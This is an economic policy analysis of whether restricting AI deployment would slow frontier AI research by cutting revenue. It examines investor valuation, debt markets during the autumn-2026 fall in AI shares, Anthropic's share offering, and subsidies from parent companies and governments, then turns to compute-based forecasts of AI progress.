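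The drug studies may be least useful on financing. In the standard theory that Filson and colleagues set out, expected profits determine how much research is worth doing, and current profits matter only if raising money from outside costs more than using the company's own. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it can withstand a bad year more easily than most drug companies. But it spent about 60 cents on research and development for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and a company spending that much can't absorb a lasting loss of revenue just by cutting other things. Finkelstein's six cents isn't directly comparable to this figure because it measures the response to one extra dollar.

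Governments also want different things from these technologies. Several European governments were content to see little research on modified crops, while the US government buys at least half of the country's childhood vaccines. Officials who regard AI as important to national power may want more AI research even while they restrict its use. If they pay for that research themselves, sales will predict the amount of research less well.

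The table shows what the drug elasticities imply for the four hypothetical restrictions considered earlier, if each rule is permanent and covers every major market. Lost sales are relative to what developers would have earned without the rule.

| Hypothetical restriction | Net loss of sales | Fall in research output at 0.25 | At 1 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in customer service | 1% | 0.25% | 1% | 1.5% |
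| Ban in several large professions | 5% | 1.25% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Human approval for most agent actions | 30% | 7.5% | 30% | 45% |
| Restrictions on nearly all uses | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 75% |

The first column of results is probably too high for the two narrow bans, because developers would keep training the same general models for their other customers. For the two broad restrictions, the whole range is plausible. The response would probably be near or below the bottom of that range for the first few years, while developers still had cash and reserved computing. It could move towards 1 or higher if investors became convinced that the market would stay closed. The effects of a rule in a single country would be smaller, roughly in proportion to that country's share of revenue.

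## Would investors keep paying if sales were restricted?

Large drug companies fund most of their research from current sales. AI developers also depend on investors who expect much higher sales later. In 2026, Anthropic took in far more cash from investors than its operations produced. If a restriction cut its sales, those investors could cover the shortfall or stop investing. Their choice should depend mainly on how long they expect the restriction to last.

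### How expected profits support investment

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Profits that arrive later are worth less today, because the investor could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. Profits that a government might forbid are worth less again. Taking both into account, the value of a developer is

*V* = the sum, over every future year *t*, of *q*ₜ × *π*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

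Here *π*ₜ is the profit the developer would make in year *t* if the government allowed its sales, *q*ₜ is the probability investors assign to the government allowing those sales, and *r* is the yearly return investors require. If a rule covers only one market, *q*ₜ falls for profits from that market and stays the same for the rest.

A hypothetical developer expects a profit of $10 billion next year, before the cost of any new research. Its profits grow by 50% a year until they reach $171 billion in the eighth year, and then stay there. Investors require a return of 12%. From the fourth year on, 60% of the profits come from one market that the company has not yet entered, such as agents that do most of the work of an office department.

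| What investors expect | Value today | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $821 billion | – |
| No profit in year 1, later profits unaffected | $812 billion | −1% |
| No profit in year 1, all later profits a year late | $733 billion | −11% |
| A 50% chance of a permanent ban on the new market | $586 billion | −29% |
| A 5% chance each year of a permanent ban on all sales | $439 billion | −47% |
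| A certain, permanent ban on the new market | $351 billion | −57% |

A one-year ban would barely reduce the company's value, because the first three years together provide less than 5% of it. Even if the company kept all its staff and computing during the ban and lost $30 billion, its value would fall by only about 4%. The ban would do more damage if it also delayed the company's growth by a year. A mature company with steady profits would be more vulnerable, since a single year's profit is about 11% of its value.

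The permanent ban on the new market doesn't reduce profits in the first three years, but it removes more than half of the company's value. Even a 50% chance of that ban costs investors far more than a guaranteed one-year ban on everything.

A lower value doesn't necessarily mean less investment. Suppose the company still has to spend $400 billion, in today's money, on research and computing to reach those profits. Investors would profit from funding it at every value in the table except $351 billion. Investment could therefore continue under several mild restrictions and then collapse under a harsher one. A real developer could also choose a smaller research programme, which would make the decline more gradual.

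The earlier formula for how much progress slows included *f*, the fraction of the lost money that investors replace. If a lasting ban led investors to invest less than they otherwise would have, *f* would be negative, and research would fall by more than it would from the lost sales alone.

Investors can change their minds before any rule exists. On 14 September 2026 the Nasdaq index fell by 147 points, or only about half a percent, after AI executives called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The executives' statements left much doubt about what would follow. Doubt can also protect a developer after a law has passed, because a later Congress could repeal it. Investors who care mostly about profits eight years away may therefore barely adjust their estimates.

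### GATE, a model of investment in AI

Epoch AI built a much larger model on the same idea that investment follows expected returns. In *GATE* (2025), investment pays for chips, data centres and research into better hardware and algorithms, all of which increase effective compute. Using more compute for training widens the range of tasks AI can do, while using more for inference is like adding digital workers to the tasks it can already do. Automation increases the economy's output, and part of that output pays for more computing.

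In Epoch's model, a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the present value of people's consumption. Epoch used a planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete. Rapid expansion costs extra, which limits how fast the planner can add capacity. An optional extension adds uncertainty about how much automation a given amount of computing will bring, with beliefs that change as results come in. Epoch expects this uncertainty to reduce investment.

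A deployment restriction could enter the model as a cap on the share of tasks that AI may do. The likely effects described here are inferred from the model's structure, not simulated. If AI could already do every permitted task, further training would open up no new ones, so it would be worth paying for only if it made the permitted tasks cheaper. Running more copies of existing AI systems would still be useful until the work reserved for people became the bottleneck. Total investment should therefore fall, with spending on training falling more than spending on inference. The economy would also produce less, leaving less to reinvest.

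A cap that the planner expected to end in two years should have a much smaller effect. Adding capacity in a hurry is expensive, so the planner would want to keep building to be ready when the cap ended. This matches the one-year ban in the table. A cap on tasks that AI can't do yet could reduce investment immediately, because part of today's training prepares AI for those tasks.

GATE's planner is more willing to invest than real investors would be, because it counts every benefit to consumers, whereas investors count only the profit they can keep. A rule that cut profit margins would therefore affect real investors more. The planner also doesn't need to convince a bank to lend to it. The model therefore helps explain why the length of a restriction matters, but is little help in judging whether a developer could find the cash to get through one.

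### Reasons to expect investors to fill the gap

Some investors have funded AI research at companies that had no sales. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and the company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In March 2026 AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion before it had a product.

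A ban on selling today's AI would not reduce these companies' expected profits, because their investors already assume zero profits in the early years.

But the entire $3 billion raised by Safe Superintelligence would have paid for only about four weeks of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. A fund can put a small part of its money into a long shot, but it can't do the same with a company that needs $100 billion. Both start-ups also attracted investors partly because their founders were famous, an advantage most companies can't copy.

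Existing shareholders have another reason to pay. If the hypothetical developer lost $30 billion during a one-year ban, shareholders who refused to cover the loss might put at risk a company still worth about $800 billion. Like a drug company that has nearly finished its clinical trials, they would find it worthwhile to continue even if they regretted starting.

A developer also doesn't need to convince every investor. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that Anthropic sold more shares than planned, even though some professionals were wary. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, thought the valuation too high given the unknowns about the size of Anthropic's market and its protection from competitors. The investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying early. Enough optimists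 can support a company that many professionals avoid, but the more money the company needs, the more optimists it has to find.

### Why lenders may leave first

A shareholder who thinks a company could become ten times as valuable may accept a substantial chance of losing everything. A lender earns at most the agreed interest, so it has much less reason to take that risk.

Suppose government bonds pay 4% and a bank is considering a one-year loan to a data-centre owner. If the bank sees a 5% chance of a ban that would leave it with only half of what it lent, it has to charge 6.8% to expect the same return as on the bonds. At a 7% chance, it has to charge about 8%. According to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026), analysts at large investment banks think data-centre bonds become much harder to sell at roughly that rate. The highest-rated data-centre bonds were already yielding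 nearly 7% by November 2026, up from less than 5% at the start of the year, so even a small additional risk might push yields to that level.

Debt now pays for much of the industry's construction. The largest data-centre operators had borrowed $296 billion in 2026 by early November, according to Goldman Sachs figures in MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). The bank had forecast $250 billion for the whole year and expected another $440 billion in 2027. AI companies' share of the main index of safer corporate bonds had almost doubled since the start of 2025, to 5.1%. Many funds that never set out to invest in AI therefore hold a lot of AI debt, and may not want more.

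Anthropic has borrowed little, but its suppliers may borrow to buy the chips it rents, and their lenders count on that rent for repayment. According to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), lenders were checking how projects would fare in an economic downturn and under what conditions large customers could reduce or cancel their commitments. If a deployment restriction made lenders doubt that Anthropic could keep paying for computing, its suppliers could find it harder to borrow even while Anthropic still had plenty of cash.

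Lenders won't treat every company alike, however. EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026) reports that in October, Morgan Stanley strategists expected the four biggest hyperscalers to keep to their plans despite higher borrowing costs, while companies with lower credit ratings might have to limit their spending. A restriction might therefore shift construction towards the richest companies before it reduced total construction by much.

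### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors became somewhat more nervous in the autumn of 2026. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, which made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. On 30 October companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and two days later the index lost another $2.5 trillion.

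Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors feared the new majority could slow the construction of data centres, and doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the American capacity expected to open in 2028. The chip maker AMD was down 15% during trading that day. Some of the worst losses were among neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI computing.

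This supports the idea that expected rules can affect investors, because the newly elected politicians had not yet taken office. But investors expected limits on building data centres, not on selling AI. Interest rates and doubts about returns were also pushing prices down, so we can't tell how much of the fall the election caused.

### Did companies spend less?

When a company's share price falls, selling new shares raises less money, and lenders may treat the fall as a warning. The fall doesn't reduce the cash the company already has, so a company that needs neither new share sales nor loans can keep spending even if its shareholders object.

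Three of the largest companies, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon, signalled in the last week of October that they would keep investing in data centres and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). Together with Meta and SpaceX, they planned to spend up to $828 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). None of the five appears to have cut its plans by early December, but this is weak evidence that they will keep investing, because they set out those plans before the worst of the fall and will not publish their next results until early 2027. All except Microsoft spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses produced, so lenders' opinions matter more to them than they used to.

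Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (中财网, 2026). It cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. The report attributes the cuts to limits on infrastructure, worse financing and growing worry about the expansion of data centres.

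A forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis bears more directly on the revenue argument. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the firm lowered its estimate of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 because frontier developers were adding new revenue more slowly, financing had tightened, and American data centres were delayed. So at least one well-informed forecaster expects weaker sales to lead companies to buy fewer chips, though it was predicting other companies' decisions four years ahead.

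### Did borrowing become harder?

The evidence of an effect is strongest for debt, particularly for weaker borrowers. Reuters reported on 9 November that some banks had become reluctant within days to finance further AI deals, even those backed by Anthropic or Google. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default had reached a record on 5 November. In October, Nebius had already dropped a plan to sell high-yield bonds and instead taken out a $3.5 billion loan secured on its assets, so lenders' caution began before the election.

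Large companies could still borrow, at somewhat higher interest rates. On 5 November, investors wanted 1.48 percentage points more interest on AI companies' safer bonds than on US government debt, compared with 0.77 points for the rest of the market. Paying that difference on everything they borrowed in 2026 would have cost the five hyperscalers about $2.1 billion a year. That is less than 0.3% of their planned spending, too little to change many decisions, so lenders refusing to lend at all are a bigger threat than higher rates.

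Even the neoclouds still had some access to money. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave was planning to borrow at least $4 billion and that its shares gained 31% in a week after strong results. CoreWeave said its capacity was largely sold out through 2027. The prices of its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter, and Oracle was renewing expiring contracts at a 20% premium.

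Strong demand reassured lenders that customers would pay for the computing. A deployment restriction would weaken that reassurance, because developers with fewer customers would need less computing and the owner of a half-built data centre would have a harder time finding a tenant. The effect on lenders could then be worse than in November, even if the restriction did not apply to construction. Parekh makes a similar distinction between limiting frontier training with a cap on computing, which would directly reduce demand for chips, and limiting it with a threshold based on what a model can do, which would not.

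### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold its shares two weeks after the worst day of the fall, so the sale was an unusually good test of whether a frontier developer could still raise money. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83. This raised $81.3 billion, about a quarter more than the original plan's maximum.

About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic also gave the banks handling the sale 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares (Anthropic, 2026). The $91.6 billion the company ultimately received matches what it would get if the banks bought all of them, as banks usually do when the price has risen.

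Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 17% above the offer price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The fall may still have cost Anthropic some money. In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, but the offer price implied only $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic had sold the same number of shares at the October valuation, it would have received $18 billion to $31 billion more, enough for two or three quarters of computing at its recent rate. This probably overstates the loss, because early expectations for a famous company can be too high in any market, and companies often price their shares low enough for the first buyers to make a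 profit. By the end of the first day, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, close to the bottom of the October range.

Investors were therefore willing to fund Anthropic even during a steep fall in AI shares. But its sales were still growing quickly, and slower data-centre construction could even help a developer that had already reserved so much capacity. A law that permanently closed Anthropic's largest future market would have reduced the profits these investors were paying for, and nothing that happened that autumn gave them reason to expect such a law.

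## Would parent companies or governments replace the money?

Most investors back a developer because they expect it to sell AI. Under a lasting ban on sales, the developer would need backers with other reasons to fund it. A company with a large business elsewhere may want better models for its own products, and a government may want them for military or economic power.

### What the other businesses earn

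Several companies that could subsidise AI from other income are already spending more cash than they produce. The table shows free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026, which is the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on buildings and equipment.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Capital spending expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $200 billion |
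| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Positive | $170 billion |
| Amazon (twelve months) | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | $220 billion |
| SpaceX | $19.6 billion | Negative | $70 billion |

These figures overstate how stretched the companies would be under a deployment restriction. Much of the money goes into data centres for cloud customers, and the companies would stop building many of these centres if those customers could no longer use AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's total also includes robots and satellites.

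A fairer test is whether profits from outside AI could support a frontier developer the size of Anthropic, which spent about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, including $9.9 billion on computing. Alphabet could do this comfortably. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $40.6 billion, including about $11 billion from Google Cloud, which rents out computing and sells AI. The remaining $29 billion or so, mostly from advertising, would cover all of Anthropic's costs and leave about $12 billion. Alphabet's operating profit also already accounts for the cost of its own AI research.

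Meta could also replace the money, though with less to spare. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Its operating profit was $22.9 billion before a large legal settlement (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

Amazon and Microsoft earn large profits, but much of that money comes from renting computing to AI companies and their customers. Amazon (2026) reported an operating profit of $28.1 billion, of which its cloud business earned $17.8 billion. The other $10.3 billion, mostly from retail, would barely cover Anthropic's computing bill. Microsoft's profit was the largest of the five, at $45.9 billion, and customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future commercial revenue, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). But at the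 end of 2025, Microsoft attributed about 45% of such contracts to OpenAI alone. A rule that kept OpenAI from selling AI would therefore threaten Microsoft's income at the same time that OpenAI needed its help.

SpaceX's satellite and rocket businesses earn too little to cover its AI spending, so it needs lenders and AI customers much as Anthropic does. Its connectivity business, mostly the Starlink internet service, made an operating profit of $2.37 billion, about an eighth of the company's capital spending. The AI segment brought in $7.56 billion, more than half of total revenue, partly by leasing computing to Anthropic and Google (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). SpaceX plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on equipment and buildings in the fourth quarter alone (Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

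Even Alphabet would find it harder to pay for the training developers plan for later years. Anthropic's compute commitments to the end of 2030 average about $27 billion a quarter, which would take nearly all of Alphabet's current quarterly profit outside its cloud business. Advertising revenue could sustain a laboratory at its 2026 size for a long time, but that revenue would have to grow a great deal to keep up with the industry's plans.

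Some restrictions might even leave Google with more money for research. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted by Gerut, described fears that AI was taking business from search. A rule that made chatbots less useful could send some consumers back to search, where Google earns advertising revenue. Google and Meta can also earn advertising revenue by using models internally to choose which ads people see, and a ban on selling AI wouldn't affect that income unless it also covered a company's own use.

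### How long would shareholders wait?

Shareholders seem to tolerate heavy spending on AI as long as the main business is doing well. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it published its results, and estimates during the day put the loss at around $500 billion (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). The company had sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes during the quarter (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). A week earlier, Meta's shares had risen by more than 5% in late trading, although its free cash flow, like Alphabet's, had turned negative. Meta's revenue had beaten forecasts, while Alphabet's search business had disappointed.

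Neither company was asking them to pay for research without products. Google came closer to doing that when it bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, when Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, by selling its services to other parts of Alphabet. Shareholders put up with the losses for years, but the losses were small enough to ignore. The 2019 loss was only slightly more than Alphabet's average daily capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

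Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, is a more expensive example. It has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, even with revenue from selling headsets. Meta's shares fell by nearly two thirds in 2022, partly because investors disliked this spending. They couldn't remove Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, because he controls most of the votes. He dismissed thousands of employees and trimmed investment, but kept the division going. Meta did not announce until October 2026 that it would move some of the division's money to AI.

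A determined founder can evidently sustain losses averaging around $14 billion a year for five years or more. That annual loss is about a third of what Anthropic now spends on computing. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, but no founder has comparable power at Microsoft or Amazon. Voting control doesn't give a founder power over lenders, though. Gerut reports that analysts expect SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Creditors could refuse to lend even if Musk wanted to continue.

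A restriction would probably move frontier training towards Google and Meta before ending it, and so reduce the number of developers more than the amount of training. If Anthropic and OpenAI ran short of money, these richer companies could hire their researchers and take over their data centres, perhaps cheaply.

### What governments have committed

Public funding for AI is large for a science budget but small compared with spending on frontier computing. The table compares several public programmes with Anthropic's computing bill, which is about $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Dollar values for foreign programmes are approximate.

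| Programme | Amount | Kind of money | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | Purchases, with a ceiling | 1 week |
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Commitments to research projects | 6.5 weeks |
| China's national AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Purchases of shares | 2.5 months |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories", 2025 | €20 billion ($23 billion) | Announced plan | 7 months |
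| Third phase of China's chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Purchases of shares | 14 months |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | $100 billion | Target for assets | 2.5 years |
| Bank of China's AI programme, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years ($140 billion) | Pledged loans and other finance | 3.5 years |

The two American programmes and the two Chinese funds come to about $61 billion, less than 7% of Anthropic's compute commitments of $900.9 billion. That total counts some money twice, because the chip fund invests in the AI fund. The larger sums at the bottom of the table are a target and a lending pledge. Loans are a poor substitute for lost sales, since a developer without sales couldn't repay them.

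The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the main American programme for using AI in science. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. New awards in October brought the total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports that the twelve larger new awards came to $159 million. That is about $13 million each, enough for a research team but not for a frontier training run. Most of this money pays scientists to apply AI to problems in fields such as energy, so only part of it can reach the companies that train the models.

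Some of the support goes from developers to the state. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are giving the programme's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Credits usually cost the giver less than their face value and may bring in future customers, but for now these developers are helping to finance the state's AI programme.

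It is also unclear how much of the Genesis money is new. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Moving existing money is the quickest way for an agency to support a new priority, but the Energy Department's entire Office of Science has a budget of a little over $8 billion a year, less than Anthropic spends on computing in one quarter.

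China's national government mostly buys shares, while its cities and provinces subsidise costs. In 2025 Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of vouchers, about $140 million, to help companies pay for computing, models and data. Some provinces have also cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. Chinese developers spend much less than Anthropic does, so a subsidy that would pay for a day or two of Anthropic's work might keep a Chinese start-up training for months.

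Gulf governments could move larger amounts more quickly. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest the state's savings, hold several trillion dollars and can invest without a yearly vote in a legislature. MGX contributed to the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026, and the Saudi state company Humain put $3 billion into xAI that month. But these funds also invest for a return, so permanently banning AI from its largest markets would deter them unless their governments valued something else, such as data centres in their own countries.

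In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan with a headline figure of €200 billion, of which companies and private investors were to provide about three quarters. The €20 billion in the table is for a few very large computing centres and also depends on private partners. A rule that stopped European businesses from using AI agents would give those partners less reason to invest, so Europe could lose part of the programme that was supposed to make up for lost sales.

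### Would governments pay for the sake of national power?

If Congress restricted most AI agents and American developers lost half their sales, the president's advisers might reason that advanced AI decides who wins wars and who leads the world economy, and that China would keep working on it and catch up if American developers cut their research. Paying the developers to continue would look cheap to them, since Anthropic's computing costs about 4% as much as the US armed forces. The Trump administration already talks about AI in these terms, and titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

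This argument makes it plausible that a government would want to help, but relaxing the restriction would be cheaper. Replacing half of Anthropic's sales would cost $34 billion a year, or 170 times the maximum value of its whole 2025 Pentagon contract, while allowing the sales again would cost the Treasury nothing. The administration chose to allow them when it lifted its June order against Anthropic. Public money therefore matters most when a restriction has too much political support at home to be easily repealed, for instance because it protects jobs.

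A government that distrusts AI enough to restrict it may also refuse to fund it, depending on why it imposed the restrictions. Legislators who want to protect patients or office workers could fund military AI without contradicting themselves, but it would be inconsistent for legislators who fear the models themselves. Governments often restrict and subsidise the same technology. China has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023 while its state funds invest in AI companies, and the European Union announced InvestAI, an AI investment initiative, six months after its AI Act came into force. But these rules are fairly mild, and they don't show what a government would do after closing most of the market.

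Supersonic flight is a harsher example. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but the armed forces kept buying supersonic aircraft. If governments treated AI the same way, developers whose models had military uses would keep much of their funding, while money for consumer products would disappear. A general model can serve both military and civilian purposes, so military money would support civilian capabilities more than it did with aircraft.

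After an OpenAI executive raised the idea of government backing for the company's financing in November 2025, David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. He was talking about an ordinary business failure, and a restriction that hurt all the major developers at once would undermine his reasoning.

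Governments can spend quickly when they treat something as an emergency. The US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines began in May 2020 and had committed more than $10 billion by the end of the year. Ordinary industrial policy is much slower. In August 2022, President Biden signed a law to subsidise chip factories, but the Commerce Department didn't finalise its $6.6 billion grant to the chip maker TSMC until November 2024.

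A two-year delay wouldn't matter much to Anthropic, because its cash would cover the loss of half its sales for about seven years. Slow government budgeting would do more harm to developers that already need new money every year. All $5 billion of the Genesis money would fill only about 15% of the gap if it went to Anthropic in a single year. Existing American programmes therefore add little to the formula's *f*, the share of lost money that someone replaces, and so do little to offset the slowdown in progress. A new programme on the scale of the vaccine effort could add much more, but Congress would have to choose to create one.

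### One country or several

A government would have the most reason to replace lost revenue if its country led in AI and restricted sales alone. If the United States did so, American developers would lose their largest market while Chinese developers kept theirs, and the fear of falling behind would be greatest. Gulf funds might also offer to finance American developers or invite them to move. The US government would have some control over that, because it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023. A European restriction would matter less to the US government, because American developers would lose some sales but could make most of their money elsewhere. No government would then have much reason to fund them.

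A restriction shared by the United States, Europe and their allies would cost developers more revenue and leave fewer rich outsiders to replace it. Including China would weaken the rivalry argument further, since developers on both sides would lose sales together. Some of the argument would remain, because deployment restrictions leave research legal. Each government would still be unsure whether the other was secretly paying for training, and might fund its own as insurance.

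Governments could also agree not to subsidise frontier training, but they would find that hard to enforce. Although both published their budgets, the United States and the European Union spent 17 years disputing each other's subsidies to Boeing and Airbus before they agreed to a truce in 2021. Part of that dispute was over whether American military and space research contracts were subsidies to Boeing. The same question would arise over a large classified contract with an AI developer, and other countries could see far less of the evidence.

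### When the state is the main customer

A developer that depends on public contracts can't easily refuse what the government asks for. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the contract was so small. If the Pentagon had covered half its costs, Anthropic would have had to choose between keeping to its principles and funding its next training run. Research would also shift towards what the government wanted, probably cyberattack and cyberdefence, intelligence analysis and the control of weapons. Deployment restrictions might therefore move money towards the dangerous capabilities that led some people to support them.

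Developers publish safety tests partly to reassure customers and the public, and a classified government project would not need to reassure either. Outside researchers couldn't examine its models, and foreign employees, on whom American laboratories rely heavily, might not be allowed to work on them. But secrecy could slow the spread of new methods to rivals, which is useful to anyone who wants slower progress worldwide. A government could also impose stricter security on a laboratory than its customers ever demanded, and would not need to rush out a product ahead of a competitor.

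Governments also tend to end up with few suppliers. After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged defence companies to merge as its budgets shrank, and 51 major American aerospace and defence contractors became five. A similar concentration in AI could protect the largest training runs even while total spending fell. Suppose five developers each spend $20 billion a year on research, and a restriction cuts the total from $100 billion to $50 billion. If the government splits the remaining money equally between two of them, each has $25 billion, more than any developer had before the restriction.

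## How much would less money slow AI progress?

Cutting research spending would not necessarily slow AI progress by the same proportion, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The size of the slowdown depends on how much progress comes from extra computing power, and on whether algorithms would keep improving without it.

### What the money buys

Research money goes mainly on computing, staff and data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mix changes as a developer builds a model. Collecting and cleaning data takes a lot of labour. Pre-training, the first stage of a training run, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training, which includes rewarding the model for completing tasks (reinforcement learning), needs less computing but many people. Developers now replace some of that labour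 with examples that other models generate, which shifts some spending from wages to computing.

According to the same report, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have made training two to six times more efficient each year. If the computing trend continued, the largest runs would use 125 times as much computing after three years and about 3,000 times as much after five. A frontier run costs about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

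Anthropic could pay for a $500 million run even after losing most of its customers, since that is less than five days of its computing bill in the third quarter of 2026. A $10 billion run would cost only about as much as one quarter's computing. A shortage of money would therefore affect experiments and later, larger runs before it stopped the next run.

Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply reduce their spending on larger runs if their investments don't generate revenue. The fivefold growth would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on algorithms. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) similarly argue from theory that exponential growth in computing can last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost, so they call revenue "a singularly important metric of AI capabilities". Both works support the claim that less revenue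 would slow progress, but neither estimates how much each lost dollar would slow it.

### A model in which progress follows computing

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much losing computing power, rather than revenue, would slow AI progress. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

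In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use computing *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As ideas get harder to find, a developer needs ever more experiments to keep up the same pace. The growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so algorithms and training runs both slow down when computing does. If the growth rate of computing halves, so that computing takes twice as long to double (fivefold growth a year becomes about 2.2-fold), the growth rate of time horizons halves too. If the research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year even then, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

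Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, a straight-line relationship with training compute explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, or 95% after adjusting for how developers balanced model size and data. This is decent evidence that training compute raises time horizons. The check didn't test the more contentious assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on researchers.

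They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projection, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implied. More distant capabilities would be delayed longer because more of the work on them falls in the slow period.

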